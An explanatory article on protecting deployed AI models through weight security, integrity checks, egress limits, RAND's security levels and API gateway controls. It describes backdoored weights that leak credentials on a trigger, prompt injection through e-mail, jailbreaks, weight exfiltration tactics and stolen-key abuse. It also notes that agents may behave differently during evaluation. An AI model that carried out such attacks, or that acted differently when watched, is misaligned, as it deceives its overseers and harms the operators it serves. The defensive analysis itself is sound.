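# Access control, versioning, integrity checks and adversarial testing for deployed AI models

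## What does it mean to control, version and test a deployed model?

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people or programs can send requests to. It consists of files on disk, software that loads those files onto specialised chips, and a network interface that receives requests and returns answers. Access control determines who may copy the files and who may use the interface. Versioning records which files and settings are in service, so that operators can tell releases apart and return to an earlier one. Adversarial testing looks for inputs that make the model fail, before attackers find them.

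These practices come from software security, and most of the usual advice still applies, but models add some difficulties. Anyone who copies the model's files has enough to run the product. A changed setting can alter the model's answers without producing an error message. Reading the files reveals very little about how the model will behave, so developers have to rely on testing to find many of the problems that code review would catch in other software.

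### From the end of training to an answer

Training produces a set of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the model learned. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as essentially one particular configuration of these values. The developer saves the weights in files, along with other files such as code, a configuration file that describes the layout of the network, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces the model works on. An artifact is any file that the deployed model depends on.

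The obvious danger here is theft of the model's weights. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with six other agencies from five countries, singles out the weights because they contain the results of the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. A thief can get all of that by copying files. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. The same is true of stolen weights. Security levels grade defences by how capable a thief they should withstand.

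The files then go into storage and on to a data centre, or to a public repository from which others download them. Someone can alter them at any of these stops. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint supply-chain guidance released in March by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, discusses this risk at length. An attacker can create a backdoor by changing the weights so that the model misbehaves when it meets a chosen trigger and otherwise works normally. An attacker can also leave the weights alone and add malicious code to the package around them, so that the code runs when somebody loads the file. NCSC-NZ cites research from 2025 in which people were still uploading such files to popular sharing platforms without the security checks flagging them. Well-meant alterations carry risks too. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI,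 more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning (further training), merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact.

To answer requests, serving software loads the weights onto the chips. At this stage the operator chooses several things that shape the answers: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the sampling settings (how random the choice of each word is), the reasoning mode, the numerical precision of the weights, and the classifiers that screen requests and answers. These choices and the serving software make up the deployment configuration. The usual problem is a change that nobody notices. An operator edits one line of the system prompt, or stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory (quantization),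 and the answers shift while the original weight files stay the same. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece, recommends downloaded models for their stability but says that quantization, serving software, prompts and settings can still affect results.

A deployed model's endpoint is the network address and interface (API) through which apps and programs call it, usually with a secret key that identifies an account. Unauthorized use can include calls made with a stolen key as well as uses by a paying customer that the provider forbids. In September 2026, NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation, which here means extracting the abilities of US models through their answers, without needing to steal weight files. According to the agencies' account in ExecutiveGov's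 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the companies spread their requests over cloud platforms, resellers and a gray market of API proxies to hide where the requests came from.

Finally, a user asks the model to go through her e-mail, and one of the messages instructs the model to download a file. The model receives her request and the message as one run of text, and may follow the instruction in the message instead of hers. This is called prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on models that act through tools, gives nearly the same example, in which hidden prompts in phishing e-mails get an e-mail-monitoring agent to download malware. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model does what its safeguards should prevent. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means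 deliberately attempting such attacks to find weaknesses.

### What a hash shows

An altered file is the easiest of these faults to detect. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short value of fixed length, called a hash or checksum. The same file always gives the same value. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits.

Take a file that contains nothing but the character 0. A computer stores that character as the eight bits 00110000. Flip the last bit and the file contains 00110001, which is the character 1. The SHA-256 hashes of the two files are:

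```
0   5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9
1   6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
```

The two hashes match at four of their 64 positions, as expected for two random strings. Flipping a single bit in a weight file of several hundred gigabytes changes its hash just as much. An operator who recorded the hash at release can therefore recompute it later to see whether anything has changed, though not what changed or whether it matters.

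Comparing hashes will not reveal tampering if an attacker can replace both the file and its recorded hash, because the two will still match. A digital signature addresses this problem. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved the file and that the file has not changed since. Because a model consists of many files, NVIDIA lists them all with their hashes in a manifest and signs the whole bundle.

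NCSC-NZ notes that checksums, hashes and signatures can verify that a dataset matches what its source published, but don't cover what happened to the data before then. The same reasoning applies to model weights.

### Three questions that people confuse

People often use "secure" loosely to cover three separate questions about a model: who may use it, whether it is the right model, and whether it behaves safely. Answering one does not answer the others. Permissions and access logs are relevant to the first question, and hashes, signatures and version records to the second. Evidence about the model's behaviour comes from tests and from monitoring in use.

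Access control, integrity checks and testing address different risks. If a bank restricts its model to twelve named employees but someone tampered with the files before they reached the bank, the restriction only limits who receives the tampered model's answers. A hash that matches the publisher's shows that the bank has the publisher's file, but that file may contain a backdoor, and the bank may have left the endpoint open to everyone on its network. Passing every test in March does not establish that the same model is running in April or that only authorized people are using it.

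Good test results are the easiest of the three to overrate, because behaviour is what users ultimately care about. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise enterprises to "establish provenance before behavior" (provenance being the record of where an artifact came from and who changed it), because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Help Net Security illustrates this with a case it reports alongside their paper. The security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented chip to plant a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with published weights. When run inside a coding tool, the model disclosed project credentials when the trigger appeared. A tester who didn't know the trigger would find it only by luck, but comparing the altered copy's hash with that of Alibaba's original would expose the change immediately.

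The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A passed test is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of how a model behaves in deployment than of how it behaves under test conditions.

### The joint guidance of April 2024

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is still the most convenient short statement of the practice. CISA's accompanying announcement, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, lists the guidance's aims as improving confidentiality, integrity and availability, mitigating known vulnerabilities, and providing ways to detect and respond to attacks. The guidance is eleven pages long, and most of its advice falls under one of the three questions.

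The agencies recommend role-based access control, in which a person's job determines what they can open, or preferably attribute-based control, which can also consider facts such as the device or the time. For example, a role-based rule might let any engineer on the serving team read the weights, while an attribute-based rule could also require them to use a managed workstation during an approved job. The agencies also recommend restricting the weights to a few privileged users under two-person control, so that nobody can act alone, and storing them in an isolated vault, a separate network zone or a hardware security module (a device built to guard cryptographic keys).

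The operator makes hashes and encrypted copies of every release to keep track of which model is which, archives them in a tamper-proof location, and keeps the hash values "and/or" the encryption keys in a secure vault or hardware module. NSA and its partners explain that nobody should find the encrypted model and the means to decrypt it in one place. Hashes also need separate storage because an intruder who can rewrite both the model and its hash can defeat the check. The operator puts all code and artifacts, explicitly including configurations and tests, into a version control system with its own access controls. Configurations need to be versioned because changing the system prompt doesn't change the hash of the weight file.

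The operator tests the model's behaviour thoroughly after any modification, including with adversarial testing, and brings in outside experts for audits and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). Before a new version goes into service, the operator fully evaluates its accuracy, performance and security. If the new version still causes problems, or an attacker compromises the system, the operator rolls back to the last state known to be good. The agencies advise preparing automated rollbacks with a human in the loop. Rollback depends on the archive, because without a stored release and a trustworthy hash the operator cannot be sure that the restored version matches the original.

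The guidance is much more specific about what to do than about how much to do. Test results must fall "within acceptable limits", which each organisation sets for itself. The guidance sets no minimum number of attacks to try and no attack success rate that would count as failure. The agencies also say that the practices may not suit every environment. The guidance works well as a checklist, but an auditor would find it hard to fail an organisation against it.

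Version 1.0, from April 2024, appears to be the current text. In July 2026 it was still available under its original date on NCSC-NZ's page *Deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely* (2024), and according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the supply-chain guidance of March 2026 lists it as further reading. The agencies have instead published related documents. NSA announced one on data security in May 2025 and one on AI in operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment) in December 2025, and the guidance on agents followed in May 2026. NSA has also renamed the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which led the 2024 work. It is now NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*.

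Its main limit is that the agencies wrote it for organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. They state that it does not apply to organisations that use systems somebody else has deployed. A company that calls a model over the internet could carry out very little of it, because it has no model files to hash or weights to protect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre publishes more general advice on using both self-hosted and third-party hosted AI systems securely.

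### Who can check what

How many of the three questions an organisation can investigate for itself depends on where it stands in relation to the files.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can compare the files in service with its own release records, test the model with the safeguards on and off, and watch how people use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that misused its model Claude, including in ways that could support biological weapons development, and attributes the discovery partly to the company's oversight of a closed system. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's own account of how well it does any of this.

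An organisation running downloaded weights, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, can hash the files, keep one version for as long as it likes and test the exact configuration it will serve. Closed models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring from the provider, as Help Net Security notes, but open-weight models often arrive as bare files, so the organisation has to add its own input filters, output moderation and rate limits. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is fair for somebody who holds the weights and wants to remove the safeguards, but the organisation's own users reach the model only through its endpoint, so any filters there still apply to them.

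Shivam compares a customer calling a hosted model to someone renting a car without being allowed to examine the engine. The customer can guard its own keys, read the model name that the provider reports, and test the model through the endpoint. The test results apply only to whatever model was behind the endpoint that day. Entrepreneur points out that an update by the provider can change the format, tone or quality of the answers and force the customer to repeat the whole evaluation. If the provider serves a different model under the advertised name (model substitution), the customer has no model file that would reveal it.

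| | Who may use it? | Is it the right model? | Does it behave safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with private weights | Controls both the files and the endpoint | Can hash the files against its own records and log the configuration | Can test with and without safeguards, and monitor use |
| Organisation running downloaded weights | Controls its own copy and endpoint, and nobody else's copy | Can check files against the publisher's hash or signature, where there is one | Can test its exact configuration; supplies its own safeguards |
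| Customer calling a hosted model | Controls its own keys and staff | Depends on the provider's statements and on clues in the answers | Can test through the endpoint, until the provider changes something |

One company can be in several of these positions at once. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it can verify the files it received, but its customers can't, so they rely on the firm to tell them what it is running.

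## Who can reach the model weights?

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but ordinary chips cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the serving software has to decrypt them and load them into the chips' memory. A popular model runs on many machines at once, and each holds the decrypted weights for as long as it serves users.

Some of those machines may belong to other companies. According to the model inventory in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, directly from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

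The developer has to protect every copy of the weights because a thief needs only one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

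### Controls on the copies

A developer needs an inventory of every copy of the weights, because it can't protect a copy it has forgotten. Among its baseline controls for model weights, RAND recommends a central inventory of the models in production, with rules about who can access them. Forgotten copies are a known route to theft. An engineer might put the weights on a test server for an experiment and leave them there afterwards, with weaker protection than the original. RAND also recommends regular backups so that the developer can recover from an attack, but each backup is another copy to protect.

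RAND also advises keeping weights on secure servers, never on local devices, and isolating the storage from outside connections. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' policy settings to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

Developers then encrypt the stored files and keep the keys elsewhere, as NSA and its partners advise. This doesn't protect weights that are in use. Confidential computing reduces that risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending models against the most capable states, identifies two remaining weaknesses. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host computer's main processor, and commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

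Role-based access doesn't have to include the weight files. Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights freely, so RAND suggests giving them a software interface that makes copying difficult. A researcher could send training examples through such an interface and get back measurements of the adjusted model without being able to download it.

Some people will still need access to the weights themselves, and developers use two-party authorization to control it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one version, in which an employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason for needing access, and waits for a second person to approve that particular request. The permission expires after a limited period. An intruder who takes over one employee's account still needs somebody else's approval. Thiergart and colleagues suggest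 enforcing the two-person rule with cryptography, so that neither person alone holds enough of the secret to proceed.

Two people can collude, and rotating the duty makes that harder. A more ordinary failure is that the second person approves requests without checking them properly. Anthropic has seen a similar problem among its employees, who often review commands written by its coding tool, Claude Code, before the commands run. It found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because reviewers almost never see a malicious one. People who approve access to weights could become careless for the same reason if they received many routine requests.

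Two-party authorization also does little against an attacker who controls the serving software, because that software has to load weights without a person approving each load. Allowlisting is more useful against such an attacker, since a machine with an allowlist runs only pre-approved programs, so malware should not start even if it reaches the machine. Anthropic uses allowlists on employees' devices. Thiergart and colleagues would require them on the machines that handle the weights, where all code would need testing and a digital signature, and nobody could write and run code interactively. They warn that an attacker might still combine approved operations to get data out, and that current confidential-computing hardware has no mechanism to prevent this.

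Logs record who accessed the weights, when, and from which machine. Software can search them for unusual activity, and developers can add honeypots, which are decoys that no honest employee has a reason to open. RAND recommends protecting the logs in hardware against more capable attackers, who might otherwise erase their traces. Even good logs help only if somebody can react in time, and a 1-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

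### Egress limits

An egress limit makes that copy much slower by capping how fast data can leave the part of the network where the weights are kept. It works because weights are very large compared with most other things that need to leave. The calculation is:

```
transfer time = file size / permitted rate
```

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it takes about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second, or 100 days at 10 gigabytes per day.

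| What the thief copies | At 1 MB per second | At 10 GB per day |
|---|---|---|
| The full 1 TB file | 11.6 days | 100 days |
| The file compressed to half its size | 5.8 days | 50 days |
| The full file, over ten channels that each have their own limit | 1.2 days | 10 days |

The delay gives defenders time to notice the theft. If they stop the 11.6-day transfer after three days, the thief has about a quarter of the file. But even a 100-day delay is not much protection if nobody is looking. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (well-resourced intruders who stay hidden in a network) go undiscovered for years. Making the 1 TB copy take three years would require a limit of about 0.9 GB per day. Thiergart and colleagues tell organisations to choose their own rate based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect.

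A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the transfer time, and a thief may accept slightly worse answers. The compression would have to happen inside the protected network, though, so an allowlist could block it.

Using several channels helps a thief only if each channel has its own limit, so the limit should apply to the total data leaving the system. A thief can also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking output (steganography). With a total limit, hiding them makes the theft harder to detect but no faster.

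Legitimate traffic is a more serious difficulty. A service that produced 10 billion tokens of answers a day, at roughly four bytes of text per token, would send out 40 GB, four times the 10 GB limit. The operator would have to raise the limit to at least 40 GB, and a thief who could use the whole allowance would then need only 25 days to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes models much larger than the outputs that must leave, and call for other controls where this is false. They also suggest reducing the output first, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. Their main use case is a developer running models internally for AI research, where outputs are probably easier to keep small than in a public chatbot.

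Developers sometimes have to move the weights, such as when they open a new data centre, and they won't want to wait 100 days to do it. But a thief could exploit any exception to the limit for these transfers. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending everything above the limit on encrypted physical media instead. They admit that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data during training.

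An attacker with enough control of the network might raise a limit that exists only in software. RAND and the SL5 draft therefore put the limit in hardware for their strongest levels of protection. Even a hardware limit on the network doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, and 1 TB fits on a drive the size of a finger. Defending against that takes guards, searches and encrypted disks.

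An egress limit also does little to protect small secrets. RAND has extended its work to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An egress limit doesn't prevent distillation through the model's answers either.

### RAND's five security levels

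The number of these controls a developer needs depends on who is trying to steal the weights. RAND's 2024 framework divides attackers into five classes and gives each a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should withstand the third class of attacker and the weaker classes.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them, though not necessarily against AI companies. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

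The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it prevents. Eight of the 38 attack vectors were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so a company that only expects criminals can leave out some defences it would need against a state.

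The table compares a few of RAND's controls at SL1 to SL4 with those that Thiergart and colleagues propose for SL5.

| Level | Attackers | Where the weights are | People's access | Data leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Kept internal, with best-effort encryption | Access controls and a log | No specific control listed |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | On servers only, with encryption keys in a management system | Stronger authentication, such as hardware security keys | Monitoring of weight copies on the organisation's network |
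| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | In central storage, on dedicated devices | Multiparty authorization | Use of weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | In isolated storage | No devices allowed near the storage setup | Hardware limit on the output rate |
| SL5 (2026 draft) | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | In isolated enclaves, each confined to one facility | Two people, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian | Hardware limit, with larger transfers on encrypted physical media |

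The biggest practical difference between SL2 and SL3 is that SL2 doesn't cover insiders. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could implement every SL2 measure and still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee. RAND's SL3 measures aim to reduce the number of people with access and restrict what each can do, which also helps against outsiders who have stolen an employee's account.

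The framework is based mostly on expert judgement. RAND describes its feasibility scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average. The experts agreed more about criminals than about states, and said that nobody knew much about the feasibility of attacks specific to AI. RAND also suspects that its scores are too low for the most capable attackers, because many of their operations never become public. It offers its lists of controls to security teams as a starting point, not a complete standard.

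### The SL3 control set and the SL5 draft

In August 2026, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which brings the middle level closer to a standard. It sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats, addressing 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for any kind of information system. Companies that already use the catalogue can add the new requirements to their existing programme. RAND designed the set so that a company could implement it in stages within six to 12 months.

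SL5 takes much longer to reach. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier AI companies falls short of it. The Task Force is a nonprofit that brings together AI developers, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security specialists. It published version 0.1 of its standard, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, in March 2026. It aims for companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within about six months of deciding to.

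Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker roughly equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, state backing, and expertise far ahead of anything public. To resist such an operation, a developer would keep its models on a network with no outside connection and put the weights in enclaves within that network, under further restrictions. The buildings would follow parts of the US government's construction rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence, including shielding against electromagnetic signals that could leak information. Only people with the highest of five levels of internal vetting could enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them would have to be there at all times.

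A developer can change a password policy in an afternoon, but constructing a shielded building or redesigning a chip takes longer. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, and leaves many other necessary controls for later. Chip features can take years to develop, so developers have to tell manufacturers what they need while the chips are still being designed.

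Thiergart and colleagues openly say they are unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough to keep out a state's agents without government help. They also don't know whether any long-distance network connection between sites could be secure enough, even with several encryption devices in a row. The draft is useful for planning, but it doesn't prove that SL5 is achievable on the Task Force's schedule.

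### What developers say they do

Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's own policy and covers a somewhat different group of attackers from RAND's similarly named SL3. The company introduced the measures as a precaution because it had not established whether the model needed them.

Anthropic's announcement mentions more than 100 security controls, aimed primarily at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic also wants to withstand hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some insiders, and broad campaigns by state-sponsored groups that don't target the company specifically. It excludes states that do target it, around ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

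Besides two-party authorization and allowlisting, the controls include extra review of code changes, signatures on changes to important repositories, and egress limits. Anthropic called the egress limits preliminary at the time and still hoped to get them low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Of its staff, 5.2% worked in security or related roles, just within the 5 to 10% that its policy anticipated.

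By February 2026, egress limits had moved to the top of a list of ten notable controls in Anthropic's risk report. The list also includes protections against stolen credentials. People with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks even when the credentials are valid. Anthropic doesn't disclose the rate of its egress limit. The figure would help a thief, but without it outsiders can't work out how long it would take to copy Claude's weights.

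Anthropic has changed its explanation for leaving out the strongest attackers. The policy in force in May 2025 excluded them on the grounds that further testing should confirm the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic says that defending against them would require security investments beyond what it has achieved. The second reason is more worrying, since a state might want the weights whether or not Anthropic can stop it.

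Anthropic sets out its plans for better protection in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it updates as it meets or changes its goals. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built a prototype and tested how much the restrictions would slow down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not built physical security to match. More broadly, it aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also wants central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, to detect suspicious behaviour by employees or AI models.

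OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have to protect weights that are in constant use. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Vijay Bolina, who used to hold that position at Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft, as did several Anthropic employees. Their contributions show some engagement with the problem at all three companies, but Thiergart and colleagues stress that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole document. The list of contributors also isn't evidence that any of the companies has adopted the standard.

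Nearly all of this is Anthropic's own account. Outside auditors have been involved, most clearly in certifications such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These certifications assess how an organisation manages security in general and provide little evidence about whether a particular class of attacker could steal its weights. Anthropic also commissioned outside audits of the initial design of its ASL-3 controls, and reports that they led to important suggestions for improvement. It doesn't name the auditors or reproduce their findings. A design audit also can't establish that people follow the design every day, and Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

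Outsiders have since found it somewhat harder to check whether Anthropic is following its own policy. Earlier versions listed specific required controls. Anthropic found the lists too rigid, and its current policy relies more on general aims, such as being highly protected against most attackers. RAND has done the opposite, with its list of 262 controls. Flexibility is sensible when attacks change quickly, but an auditor can check whether a control is in place much more easily than whether an aim has been met.

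### Who counts as an insider?

The sharpest disagreement about Anthropic's measures is over the insiders the company excludes. It defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights", even if that person doesn't have permission to access the weights themselves.

In a public exchange with an Anthropic employee, one critic argued that this definition covers far more people than readers would expect. Managers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft can reach the machines that run Claude, and some of these companies compete with Anthropic. If these managers count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic's claim to be well protected doesn't apply to them. The critic thought that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, might have the opportunity and a motive to take the weights.

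The employee had understood the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and couldn't explain the wording even after asking around. On this narrower reading, a data-centre worker who can touch the machines but isn't authorized to access the weights is among the people Anthropic tries to stop. The employee had the impression that the company was highly protected against such workers, but said that the judgement was somebody else's to make and didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

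The critic found this harder to believe than the original claim. The critic argued that a moderately sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack of machines running Claude could probably extract the unencrypted weights. Another participant replied that being near a machine is different from having access to its data. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data. The participant said that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps that would undermine this claim, and considered Amazon representative of any competent cloud provider.

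Nitro protects well against a manager logging in and copying a file, but less well against someone who opens the machine and tampers with the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues support the critic on this point, saying that commercial confidential-computing products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. That doesn't settle how difficult such an attack would be in a guarded data centre, where the thief would also have to avoid cameras and coworkers.

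Anthropic says that partners who run its models must have security equivalent to its own, including role-based access, audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insider threats, and approval of access for model deployments. If partners follow these requirements, a dishonest technician acting alone would have difficulty reaching the weights. The requirements are less reassuring about a senior executive who can get others to ignore violations, which was the critic's main concern. Outsiders would need audits of the partners' sites to judge either case.

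The definition would be easy to fix, but the February 2026 risk report repeats it. RAND's SL3 definition has no comparable exception and includes disgruntled employees among the attackers a system should withstand. A company that meets ASL-3 therefore does not necessarily meet SL3.

Government guidance on data centre security is at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft released for comment in July, analyses threats and security gaps at these sites and offers basic recommendations. In October, Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its goals for July 2027 because it is building more data centres of its own. It will be more directly responsible for workers at those sites than it is now for a cloud provider's employees.

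## Who can call the model, and with what permissions?

People can use or misuse a model by sending requests to its endpoint, usually without needing its weight files. The operator decides who can call the endpoint, which models each caller may use, and how much they may use them.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a hospital builds an app on a hosted model, and a nurse uses it to summarise a referral letter. The hospital's server first checks that the nurse is logged in and is allowed to open that patient's letter. It then sends the provider the letter's text, the model's name and the hospital's credential. The provider usually can't tell one nurse from another, because every request arrives under the hospital's account.

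The provider's gateway, the software in front of the model, first authenticates the caller by identifying the account and checking the credential. A web API normally answers a missing or invalid credential with error code 401. The gateway then authorizes the request by checking whether the account may call the requested model and use the requested functions, such as searching the web or running code. If not, it returns a 403. The gateway should never skip authorization just because the credential is valid.

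Next comes the rate limit. In a common design, each account has a store of permits that refills at a steady rate, and every request uses one up:

```
most requests in t seconds = size of the store + refill rate × t
```

If an account has a store of 100 permits that refills at two per second, it can send at most 220 requests in its first minute and 120 in each minute after that. Requests over the limit return a 429 error. A spending limit caps the account's bill, usually per day or month. Operators of language models need both limits because a very long request can cost hundreds of times as much as a short one.

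Classifiers screen both the input letter and the output summary. Anthropic built the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 from a written list of prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses. It generated example conversations for each category and trained language models to tell the categories apart. At first the classifiers blocked only content related to biological weapons, so a referral letter should pass.

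Finally, the provider logs the account, the time, the model, the amount of text and the outcome of the checks. If it also keeps the text for a while, slower and more accurate software can search it for misuse that the classifiers missed. Anthropic uses such offline monitoring, which happens after the answer has been sent, to find jailbreaks and to estimate how often its classifiers block legitimate requests. But a customer such as a hospital may not want anyone else to keep its patients' letters. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes Anthropic's attempt to accommodate such customers by combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

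The gateway checks credentials, permissions and limits without involving the model. A clever prompt may get the model to ignore its instructions, but it won't make the gateway accept an expired credential. Operators should therefore enforce permissions in the gateway wherever they can, rather than rely on a system prompt that tells the model whom to help.

### Keys, short-lived tokens and permissions

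The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that the customer includes with every request. Anyone who has the key can use the account until somebody revokes the key. Keys leak easily because developers paste them into code. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that collected keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. Malware also searches for the configuration files of coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text, according to SecurityBrief.

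An app that uses short-lived credentials proves its identity to a separate login service, which issues a token that works for, say, 15 minutes. Someone who finds last week's token in a log file can't use it. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* recommends such tokens over API keys alone, even for servers inside a company network, partly because the tokens make it easier to track individual users' activity.

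Token expiry doesn't help much if a thief can keep getting new tokens. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 entered a victim's cloud through a misconfigured service account key, a long-lived credential meant for software. It also ran a fake portal where visitors pasted data containing an active access token, which let the group bypass passwords and multi-factor authentication.

Once the gateway knows who is calling, it has to look up that caller's permissions. A small security company might use these:

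| Caller | Call the general model | Call the restricted cyber model | Change the system prompt | Create keys or raise limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support app | Yes | No | No | No |
| Security analyst | Yes | Only on a managed laptop, during an approved job | No | No |
| Platform engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Account administrator | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of the permissions in this table are role-based. The analyst's access to the cyber model is attribute-based and ends automatically when the job closes. Attribute-based rules are more precise but easier to get wrong, because the gateway needs current information about every job and laptop.

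The restrictions in the last column limit the damage from a stolen credential. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that UNC6993 tried to create additional API keys and switch on AI services in its victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. A credential that can only call one model can't be used to create keys or switch on services.

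### Tiered access

A vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to ask questions that a biological weapons classifier would block. Under tiered access, a provider gives vetted users capabilities or exemptions that other users don't get.

Anthropic set up exemptions of this kind along with its classifiers in May 2025. To qualify, an organisation needs an established relationship with Anthropic, which verifies that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security measures and has followed the usage policy. Anthropic can then exempt it from certain classifier actions while continuing to monitor its use. If Anthropic finds potential misuse, or use outside the scope of the exemption, it can turn the classifiers back on. The classifiers run on the provider's side, so Anthropic doesn't have to recall anything from the customer. The main drawback is that a well-intentioned new laboratory has no relationship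 or history to point to.

Anthropic restricted access to the entire Claude Mythos Preview model, which it announced on April 7, 2026. The company said that in tests Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Engineers without formal security training asked it to look for ways into a system overnight and had working exploits in the morning. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists the eleven outside partners that first received access for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Around 40 more organisations could use it. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

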